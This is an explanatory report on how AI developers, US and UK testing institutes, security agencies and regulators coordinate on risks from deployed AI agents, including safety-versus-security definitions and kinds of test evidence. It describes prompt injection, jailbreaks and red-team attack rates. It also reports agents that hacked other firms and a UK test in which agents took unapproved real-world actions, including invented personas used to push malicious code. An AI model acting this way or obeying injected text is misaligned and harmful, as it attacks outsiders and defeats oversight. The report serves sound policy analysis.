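# How AI safety teams, security agencies and regulators coordinate on the risks of deployed AI systems

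## The organisations involved and what each contributes

When an AI company deploys a powerful model, four kinds of organisation share the job of preventing it from causing serious harm. The company's own safety staff test the model and build protections around it. Government institutes run their own tests. Security agencies watch for hostile states and criminals who might attack the model or use it against others, and regulators enforce the applicable law. None of them can do the job alone. The developer has the model and the records of its use, but does not know what a foreign intelligence service is planning. A security agency may know that but have no access to the model. A testing institute can learn a good deal from both but cannot order anyone to act, while a regulator has legal power but relies on the others for much of its information.

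The arrangement is only a few years old, and in the United States much of it is voluntary. Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, US officials now write "super intelligence" (SI) for what others call AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the technology itself did not change.

### Deployed systems, agents and safeguards

A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a developer adjusts in training until the model gives useful answers. An agent is a model with extra software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through a task without a person approving each step. The official US definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), similarly describes a system that interacts with an environment, receives information and takes actions by itself towards a goal someone has specified.

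A deployed system is one in real use. The public may use it through an app, a business (called a deployer) may build it into its own product, or the developer's staff may use it to write the company's software. Internal use is easy to overlook because there is no launch and outsiders may not hear of it, but an agent with access to a company's code and servers can still do damage.

A model in training or under test is not deployed in this sense, but it matters here if it can reach the internet. If an agent under test gets online and breaks into another firm's server, that firm has the same problem as if a paying customer had sent the agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts about 30 disclosed cases in which agents misbehaved during training or testing, about half of which reached outsiders. Parnes co-founded a security company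 and was writing an opinion piece, so the count deserves some caution. But the US agencies also recognised an overlap between testing and deployment, noting that the practices they wrote for training and evaluation may also apply to deployers.

Developers and governments use capability evaluations to find out what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as a series of hacking problems, and measure how many it completes. Agents are harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight (Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a bad mistake it made along the way.

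Safeguards are measures that block or detect harmful use of a model or harmful behaviour by it. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they monitor what users and agents do. They also use classifiers, programs that sort text or activity into categories such as "harmless" and "possible attack" and can stop an answer or alert a human reviewer. Government evaluators often ask to test a model without its safeguards, because a model that is safe to offer to the public with them may still have dangerous abilities.

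### Who knows what, and who answers to whom

A developer's safety team can observe a model more closely than any other group. It can run the model thousands of times before release, compare versions, and examine the logs of suspicious accounts after release. It can usually tighten a classifier or close an account quickly. The team advises on whether to release a model, but executives decide, and they answer to a board and investors. Companies also hire private evaluation firms to check their work, but according to the Associated Press report, a company can limit such a firm's access or stop using it.

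The main American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently provided versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other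 agencies comment on the work through the TRAINS Taskforce.

CAISI cannot order a developer to change or hold back a model, but it has some indirect influence. According to NIST, it has agreed with the General Services Administration, which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI systems that agencies may buy. Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an odd duty for a body that may need to compare findings with foreign regulators.

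CAISSI's reporting line is less clear than it was. Officially, the centre answers to the Commerce Secretary through NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The centre has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The same Associated Press report, of November 8, 2026, said that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. On November 24, however, the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do. The draft covers methods, whereas Congress had asked in August about the missing reports on particular systems.

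The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department. It too tests AI systems by agreement with developers and has no legal power to stop a release.

Security agencies focus first on attackers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, runs a Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, SISC aims to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry, and works with companies and universities to find weaknesses that adversaries could use. Its distinctive contribution is intelligence about those adversaries, much of which it cannot share freely. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so its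 analysts answer to people whose first concern is national defence.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does the more public part of the work. It helps civilian agencies and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals defend their networks, and it takes reports of cyber attacks. CISA has also rehearsed with AI companies. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes sessions in which participants talked through made-up incidents to see what they would need to tell one another. The second session tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators. In a real emergency, CISA would probably know which operators to warn, but it would not know what the model had been doing.

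Regulators have legal powers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers must give the office documentation, and the Commission can fine them. The office has also been part of the international network of testing institutes, where *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists it alongside the British and American institutes. California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, has a much narrower role. Under a state law in force since January 2026, it receives reports of critical safety incidents from large AI developers. It answers to the governor, and the state's attorney general, not the office, can take a developer to court for penalties.

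President Trump announced the White House Super Intelligence Force, which belongs to none of these groups, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton said it had 120 days to produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, the Force must also review how the government receives reports of breaches and other incidents. The charter calls for strengthening the federal response "under existing authorities", so the Force coordinates bodies that already have powers and does not seem to gain any over developers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice,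 a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the Force's leadership shows the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

### From promises to testing agreements

Belfield notes that, until recently, governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it, unless the developer chose to tell them earlier. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect the weights and share information about risks with governments and each other. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. As MeriTalk recounts, a 2023 executive order also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute has since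 been renamed twice and is now CAISSI. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to fit its own priorities, and on May 5, 2026 CAISSI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. In *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Axios quotes a spokesperson as saying that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

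In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scores 16 companies on the commitments they made in 2023. The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the White House text, and applied all 30 to every company. Two of the researchers independently scored every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by December 31, 2024. A zero therefore means that the team found no such evidence, and does not show that the company broke its commitment.

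The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Four of the indicators concern information sharing:

| What the company had to show | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 (100%) |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) |
| Its forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) |
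| It shares non-public information with government | 2 (12.5%) |

The perfect score in the top row means very little. Every company got the point by joining a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute ran, and Wang and colleagues could not establish that members told one another about risks there. In the bottom row, OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point through their 2024 agreements with the institute. Google and Microsoft would presumably earn it now under the same rule, making four of 16 (xAI is not counted because it did not sign the 2023 commitments). Even this point shows only that a channel exists, not how much information passed through it or whether anyone acted on what they learned.

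The method is also biased in the other direction, because it relies on public evidence and will tend to undercount dangerous findings that companies share with governments in confidence. As the researchers acknowledge, a company may have no right to disclose that it shared such a finding, so the 12.5% is best read as a minimum.

The paper also found that only Google and Inflection had published enough to show that they empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Of the eight commitments, companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which matters a great deal to security agencies because a thief who copies the weights has the model. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure must be closer to the truth, because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds,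 so the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to check whether companies carried them out. In September 2026, leading companies joined another voluntary safety pact with the White House. As of the Associated Press report in November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

### One risk, from test to restriction

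These organisations depend on each other for information. Suppose a developer's safety team tests a new agent with its safeguards off and finds that in 3 of 20 attempts it can break into a remote-access program that many hospitals use. The team knows how the agent did it, but not how many hospitals run the vulnerable version, which CISA might know, or whether a criminal group is already looking for the same flaw, which the NSA might know. The government needs the team's findings, but the developer decides whether to send them, either directly or through CAISI. The developer also needs information from the government. If the NSA does know of such a group, its analysts may be able to tell the developer only that the matter is urgent, without saying why.

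Forwarding a test report that shows a result of "3 of 20" is not enough. Someone also has to explain what the result means, because a safety researcher and a security analyst can both read the number correctly and draw different conclusions. The safety researcher may see an unreliable ability, well below the level at which company policy requires extra protection. To the security analyst, it is a working weapon, because an attacker who can try twenty times needs to succeed only once.

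The company's executives decide whether to release the agent. CAISI's evaluators can only raise concerns about the result. The company adds a classifier that looks for attacks on remote-access software and puts the agent on sale in the United States and Europe. In Europe, the AI Office can ask for the documents behind the release decision.

Six weeks later the security staff of a hospital find an intruder on their network. The same night the classifier raises an alarm about an agent run by a small IT firm, one of the developer's customers. The firm had asked the agent to list the machines on its own network, and the agent had gone on to other people's networks. The developer has the record of the agent's actions, the IT firm has the instructions it gave, and the hospital has the traces of the break-in. None of them yet knows the others are looking at the same event. The hospital may well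 call CISA, whose staff have no reason at first to suspect an AI agent. Information now has to pass between four organisations, at least two of which have never dealt with each other.

At a NIST workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, practitioners stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems, know which company is responsible for what, and get evidence they can use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Six months later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as something to clarify.

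The parties may also disagree about what has happened. The hospital considers the incident a break-in, while the safety team thinks an agent exceeded its instructions. A company lawyer will want to know whether it is a "critical safety incident" that the company must report to California. The description they settle on affects who gets a report and how soon.

By morning the safety team wants to cut off the agent's network access for every customer. It can tighten the classifier on its own, but only an executive can switch off a feature that thousands of businesses pay for. Outside the company, CISA can warn other hospitals, and the Office of Emergency Services can receive a report. The AI Office has legal powers over the model in Europe, but its staff would first need evidence that is still spread across three sets of logs. If the executive agrees and the restriction goes out that afternoon,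 CAISI's evaluators will want to repeat the original test on the restricted version, so the developer will have to give them the model again.

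## Safety and security as two definitions of the danger

When the hospital's staff call the event a break-in and the safety team calls it an agent exceeding its instructions, each group is using its profession's usual terms. Engineers generally use "safety" to mean protection from accidents and "security" to mean protection from deliberate harm. For example, a car's brakes wearing out is a safety failure, while somebody cutting them is a security failure.

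*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this division to AI. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "causing unintended harmful outcomes", even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Such an attack involves an asset (the model's weights, for example), an adversary who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability the adversary can use. A self-driving car can be safe on ordinary roads and still be insecure because a hacker could take it over, while biased advice from a medical system is a safety problem even if the system keeps its records secure.

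Their comparison comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line that may flip some of the digits. She uses a public formula to compute a short number from the message, called a checksum, and sends that too. Bob runs the same formula on the message he receives and compares the results. With a 32-bit checksum, a badly garbled message has about one chance in 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) of passing. Now suppose Eve can replace what Alice sends. She writes her own message, runs the public formula on it and sends both, and Bob's check passes every time. The checksum still detects noise, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the formula. For that, Alice needs a message authentication code, which mixes in a secret key that only she and Bob hold, so Eve cannot compute the right number for her message.

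### Failure rates and worst cases

An engineer dealing with accidental failures wants to know how often they do damage. Qi, Huang and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that such failures stay fairly stable once someone has identified them, so a large sample gives a reasonable estimate of the rate, rare surprises aside. Suppose an assistant mishandles one request in a million and receives 10 million a day. The engineer can expect about ten bad answers a day and decide whether that is tolerable.

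A security analyst would ask whether anyone can trigger the failure on purpose. If an attacker finds a phrasing that works and keeps sending it, the failure rate for that attacker is 100%, whatever the average for other users. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that estimating probabilities from past data is less useful in security, and that it is better to plan for the worst case.

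The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard. Qi and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests may reduce the accidental harm that ordinary users run into, even if the training fails against a determined attacker. They disagree with critics who concluded that such training was worthless because researchers keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore it. As evidence, they cite image-recognition research from 2019, in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped a model cope with common kinds of image corruption.

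The difference also affects what people are willing to publish. Noise does not read research papers, so a safety team that finds an accidental failure usually has good reason to describe it in detail and let other developers look for it. An adversary might read the same description and use it. Lin and colleagues list this among the tensions between the two fields: the openness that helps with debugging and trust can also reveal weaknesses. Security staff therefore tend to ask who needs to know. (They do publish flaws, but usually after the maker has had time to fix them.)

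Qi and colleagues report that negotiators handled nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and that the two fields developed different laws, policies and ways of sharing information. As recently as 2023, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the two communities would benefit from sharing more knowledge.

### Intent and direction

Lin and colleagues sort risks mainly by intent. Qi and colleagues sort them by the direction of the harm. They define safety as preventing a system from harming the outside world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The two approaches usually classify a risk the same way, so it is easy to miss that they use different criteria.

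Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Claude Chaudet had already separated the questions in 2010, in research on critical infrastructure. They compared definitions from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found that the industries used "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Grid engineers, for example, have long called a network secure if it keeps running after the sudden loss of a line, whether a storm or a saboteur brought the line down. The two researchers called their framework SEMA, for "System vs. Environment, Malicious vs. Accidental". People who use it say where the harm comes from, where it lands and whether anybody meant it. A simplified version for AI looks like this:

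| | Nobody intends harm | Somebody intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system suffers the harm | A cooling failure ruins a training run | A spy copies the weights |
| People outside suffer the harm | A chatbot gives a patient wrong advice | A user gets help with a weapon |

Almost everyone would call the wrong advice a safety problem and the stolen weights a security problem. The other two cases are harder to classify. The weapon is a security problem if we sort by intent, but a safety problem if we sort by direction. The cooling failure is a safety problem by intent but has no obvious place by direction, because it harms the system without involving a malicious outsider.

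### What "AI security" covers

The phrase "AI security" has a further ambiguity, because it may refer to the security of AI systems or to the effect of AI on everyone else's security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, deliberately include both. They interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, held an expert workshop and ranked the field's priorities. One of the ten most important is a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing model weights, which protects the AI system. Another is research on getting AI to write more secure code, which protects whoever runs the resulting software. (Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. RAND, the research organisation where others on the team work, had independent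 reviewers check for bias.)

Governments often use "security" to mean national security, which is broader still. NIST's page on CAISSI lists the centre's duties, starting with improving "the security of SI systems". Next is testing for threats to national security, and later items cover hidden backdoors in foreign systems and the state of international competition. So a message saying "we have an AI security problem with the new model" could mean that someone has stolen the model, that it is good at writing malware, or that it is Chinese and may contain a backdoor. Different people would need to deal with each of these problems.

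The meanings overlap. The top priority in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues is a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets. Such a theft is an attack on an AI system, and it also gives a rival state the model's capabilities.

### Three cases that do not fit

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read. Suppose an agent sorting a manager's email forwards the last ten invoices to an outside address because one message contains an instruction to do so in white text. Lin and colleagues reasonably class this as a security matter, since it involves an attacker, an asset and a vulnerability.

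Prompt injection works because the model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from text it is merely reading, and that weakness can cause harm without an attacker. An agent summarising a software manual might read "delete the old folder before you continue" and delete the folder. The flaw is the same in both cases, and the fix probably is too. Lin and colleagues describe an overly trusting model as an alignment problem (a failure to make the model pursue what people want) that attackers can exploit. Defining safety as the part of the problem that has no adversary therefore fails for prompt injection, because a safety team that left it to the security staff would be ignoring a fault in its own model.

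A user who wants help with a weapon does not fit neatly under the definition of security. For example, someone might log in to his own paid account, ask in plain words how to make a nerve agent, and get a useful answer. He intends harm but has not attacked the AI system, since he has not stolen its weights, disrupted the service or tampered with anything. The case does not fit neatly under safety either, unless "unintended" means unintended by the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 avoids this problem by defining safety broadly enough to include keeping people from using AI for "nefarious purposes". Lin and colleagues prefer narrower definitions and accept that misuse will fall under both safety and security.

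If the same user needs a jailbreak to get his answer, the security definition applies again, because he has defeated one of the system's protections. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over this, in which critics said that jailbreaks hardly mattered because the bomb-making instructions researchers extracted were naive and impractical. From a security point of view, the system failed however bad the instructions were, because it was supposed to refuse and someone got past the refusal. The critics were judging the models of 2024 and earlier, and their argument, unlike the security one, depended on models staying bad at giving such instructions.

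Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which people feed hostile inputs to a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. Their example of the harm this can do is Microsoft's Tay, which users taught to post racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

The hardest case to classify is an agent that attacks an outsider without any human adversary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. For the victim, this is a security breach like any other. But the adversaries Lin and colleagues list are hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. These are all people or groups with their own purposes, and this kind of attack may involve no such adversary. The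 developer can truthfully say that nobody intended the attack, which makes it a safety failure.

The usual safety methods do not fit well either. An engineer who estimates a failure rate from past runs assumes that the fault will not adapt. Noise on Alice's line does not adapt to the checksum, but an agent that finds one route blocked may try another. Such an agent fits neither definition, because the danger arises unintentionally, like an accident, but behaves like an attack. Gekker and colleagues allow for such events by including agents that "become the threat vector". The experts they consulted gave fifth place for cost-effectiveness to threat models for AI systems that attack the infrastructure running them.

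The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 avoid the question of intent. According to ExecutiveGov, they cover agents that act without instruction and undermine an operator's rules or controls, and they draw on established methods for handling cyber incidents. Leaving intent out seems sensible, because investigators can check what an operator allowed and what the agent did more easily than they can settle what the agent "wanted".

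### Whether shared definitions would help

Lin, Qi and Gekker and their colleagues all call for clearer terms. Their case for a shared taxonomy comes down to four premises:

1. Safety teams, security agencies and regulators mean different things by the same words.
2. As a result, some risks go to the wrong people or to nobody.
3. The parties could agree on one set of definitions and keep to it.
4. They would then handle those risks better than they do now.

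There is very good evidence that people use "safety" and "security" differently, but much weaker evidence that this causes harm. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume that the phrase includes defence against attackers. Policymakers who are used to separating the two words then write rules that omit that defence. This could easily happen, but neither Qi's team nor Lin's documents an incident that someone mishandled because of the terminology.

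Differences in definition seem to do less harm when they are stated openly. The US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded research on defending against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such research through its own programme. A researcher the foundation turned away at least knew why and could seek funding elsewhere.

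Agreement has been hard to reach. One team separates safety from security by intent and another by direction, while the *International AI Safety Report* puts malicious use under safety. Qi and colleagues cite a security writer who treats AI safety as a branch of AI security. Each proposal for a common definition adds another competing definition. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet's approach requires less agreement, because each profession can keep its own words as long as it says which cell of the table it means.

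One objection is that even complete agreement on terminology might change little, because the differences in wording come from differences in mandate. CISA's job is to deal with cyber attacks. If everyone agreed to call bad medical advice from a chatbot a "security" problem, CISA would still have no doctors to assess it. *AI Security Priorities* may reflect similar doubts. It includes harmonised terminology in its agenda but not among its ten most important priorities, where sharing information and incident reports ranks second.

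The objection is strong against the claim that definitions would improve the handling of risks in general, but weaker against a modest version of that claim. The hospital in the earlier example could lose a day because its report of a "break-in" reached people who had no reason to think about AI agents. A common form with boxes for intent and direction might prevent that delay, but only if some office had the staff and the duty to act on it.

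### Three changes of name

The British and American governments made three name changes between February 2025 and September 2026, which give some evidence on whether words or mandates determine what government bodies do.

Britain was the first to make the change, turning its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's remit shifted, but its main job and its lack of legal power stayed the same. It also did not adopt the engineers' narrow meaning of "security", since its staff still study how people might lose control of an AI system, which Lin and colleagues would call safety.

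On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said it would focus on "demonstrable risks" and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, though the centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

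People disagreed about how much this mattered. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. But MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the core mission was continuing under a new name.

Both are partly right, because the centre stayed inside NIST and kept testing models, but its stated priorities changed. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas. They included spreading AI through the US economy, helping other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, but not loss of control. Seven months later the centre was co-writing guidance on agents that break their operators' rules. No change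 to the centre's name or formal remit explains this shift. It more likely happened because agents had started breaking into other companies' systems.

The switch to "super intelligence" in September 2026 is the cleanest test, because almost nothing changed except the words. President Trump ordered the switch in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The stated reason is that the new name conveys "the true capabilities" of the technology, according to a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. For now, "SI" means whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the order's full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

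CAISSI's description of its field has changed little except in terminology. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described the centre's field as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The current page uses the same phrase, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The new term can cause confusion of its own. "Super intelligence" already means an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every field, as Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, pointed out in remarks that TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* reprinted from Newsweek. A safety researcher in London who receives an American notice about an "SI control incident" might picture a machine far cleverer than any human, when the notice is about a coding agent that ignored a file permission. The researcher will soon learn the American usage,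 but joint work will need a translation until then.

The order has had little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, imposes no obligation on private parties and contains no penalty. Late in November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the commission gave no immediate details, and a binding rule would probably require a formal process and might face a free-speech challenge.

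One clause of the order could still affect legal duties. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can make that change. If it did, laws that rely on the current definition might cover more or fewer products than they do now.

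## What a test result proves to each side

Most of what the parties know about a danger comes from tests, and a result means little until they know what kind of test produced it. Suppose an official hears that a model "broke into a computer during testing". The official would learn about the model's skill if an evaluator had told it to break in, and about its behaviour if nobody had asked.

The table lists five common kinds of evidence. A propensity test measures a system's tendency to misbehave, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

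| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Conclusion it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation with safeguards reduced | What can the model do if skilled people try to get the most out of it? | Users of the public version could get the same result |
| Propensity test | What does the model do in a certain situation when nobody has asked for harm? | It will misbehave equally often in real use |
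| Red-teaming | Can people who try to defeat the protections do so, and with how much effort? | If this team failed, everyone will |
| Monitoring of live use | What has the deployed system been doing? | Nothing happened while the alarms were quiet |
| Safety case | Does all the evidence together justify a particular use? | The system is also safe for a different use |

### What a model can do

In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's network. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to take control of the research systems. The institute did not plant a way in, so the model must find its own. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened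 cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection, but no security staff were watching. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, which the researchers call "assumed compromise". The result is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do once they are partly inside such a network, but the test did not measure how hard it would be for them to get that far.

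Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, published its own interpretation of the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said they did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. These positions are consistent because defenders have to prepare before anyone has proof and, as Haigh pointed out, the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

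A failed capability evaluation is harder to interpret than a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not solve Zero Energy with the software, time and computing it had. Evaluators usually limit an agent's computing, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes both the ability they measure and how fast the field seems to be advancing. The institute therefore describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate of ability.

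A high score can mislead if the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI worried that this might have happened when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

The choice of target also has a large effect on the result. Irregular, the security-testing company, tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. Someone who read only Irregular's results would judge the model less capable than someone who read only UK AISI's. Both could be right, because an attacker in a network can combine small weaknesses in how several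 systems fit together, and a single well-made product probably offers fewer of them.

Because test results depend so much on method, government institutes have also tested models together. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The wider international network ran a joint exercise on agents in July 2025, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. AISI says the purpose was to improve methods for testing agents. The network met again in Seoul in 2026 to work on common practice.

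If two countries' institutes test the same model but one gives it ten times as much computing power, the model may pass in one country and fail in the other without either institute making a mistake. The institutes can tell whether they disagree about the model only if they have first agreed on the computing limit, the instructions and what counts as success.

### Two kinds of red-teaming

In armed forces and in computer security, a red team plays the enemy. A bank might hire one to break into its network and reach the payment system, often without warning the staff on duty. The exercise tests the whole organisation, including whether staff notice the intrusion and how they respond. AI safety teams usually use the term more narrowly, for people who attack the model and its safeguards, mostly by looking for prompts that produce answers the model should refuse.

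Zero Energy had no defenders, so it could not test what a military or corporate red team would test. Haigh's remark about capable security teams refers to this lack of defenders.

Safety red-teamers often measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. UK AISI's staff took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests) in earlier models and several hours in later ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The extra hours will put off many casual users, but a criminal group can spend that time and then share the method.

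OpenAI now reports some results in a form that accounts for persistent attackers. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it resists all *n*. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, also allowed repeated attempts at prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol with 15 attempts per scenario.

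### A test that reached real people

Besides switching off safeguards, evaluators sometimes give agents internet access to bring a test closer to what a capable human attacker could do. In July 2026 this combination caused an incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

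In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

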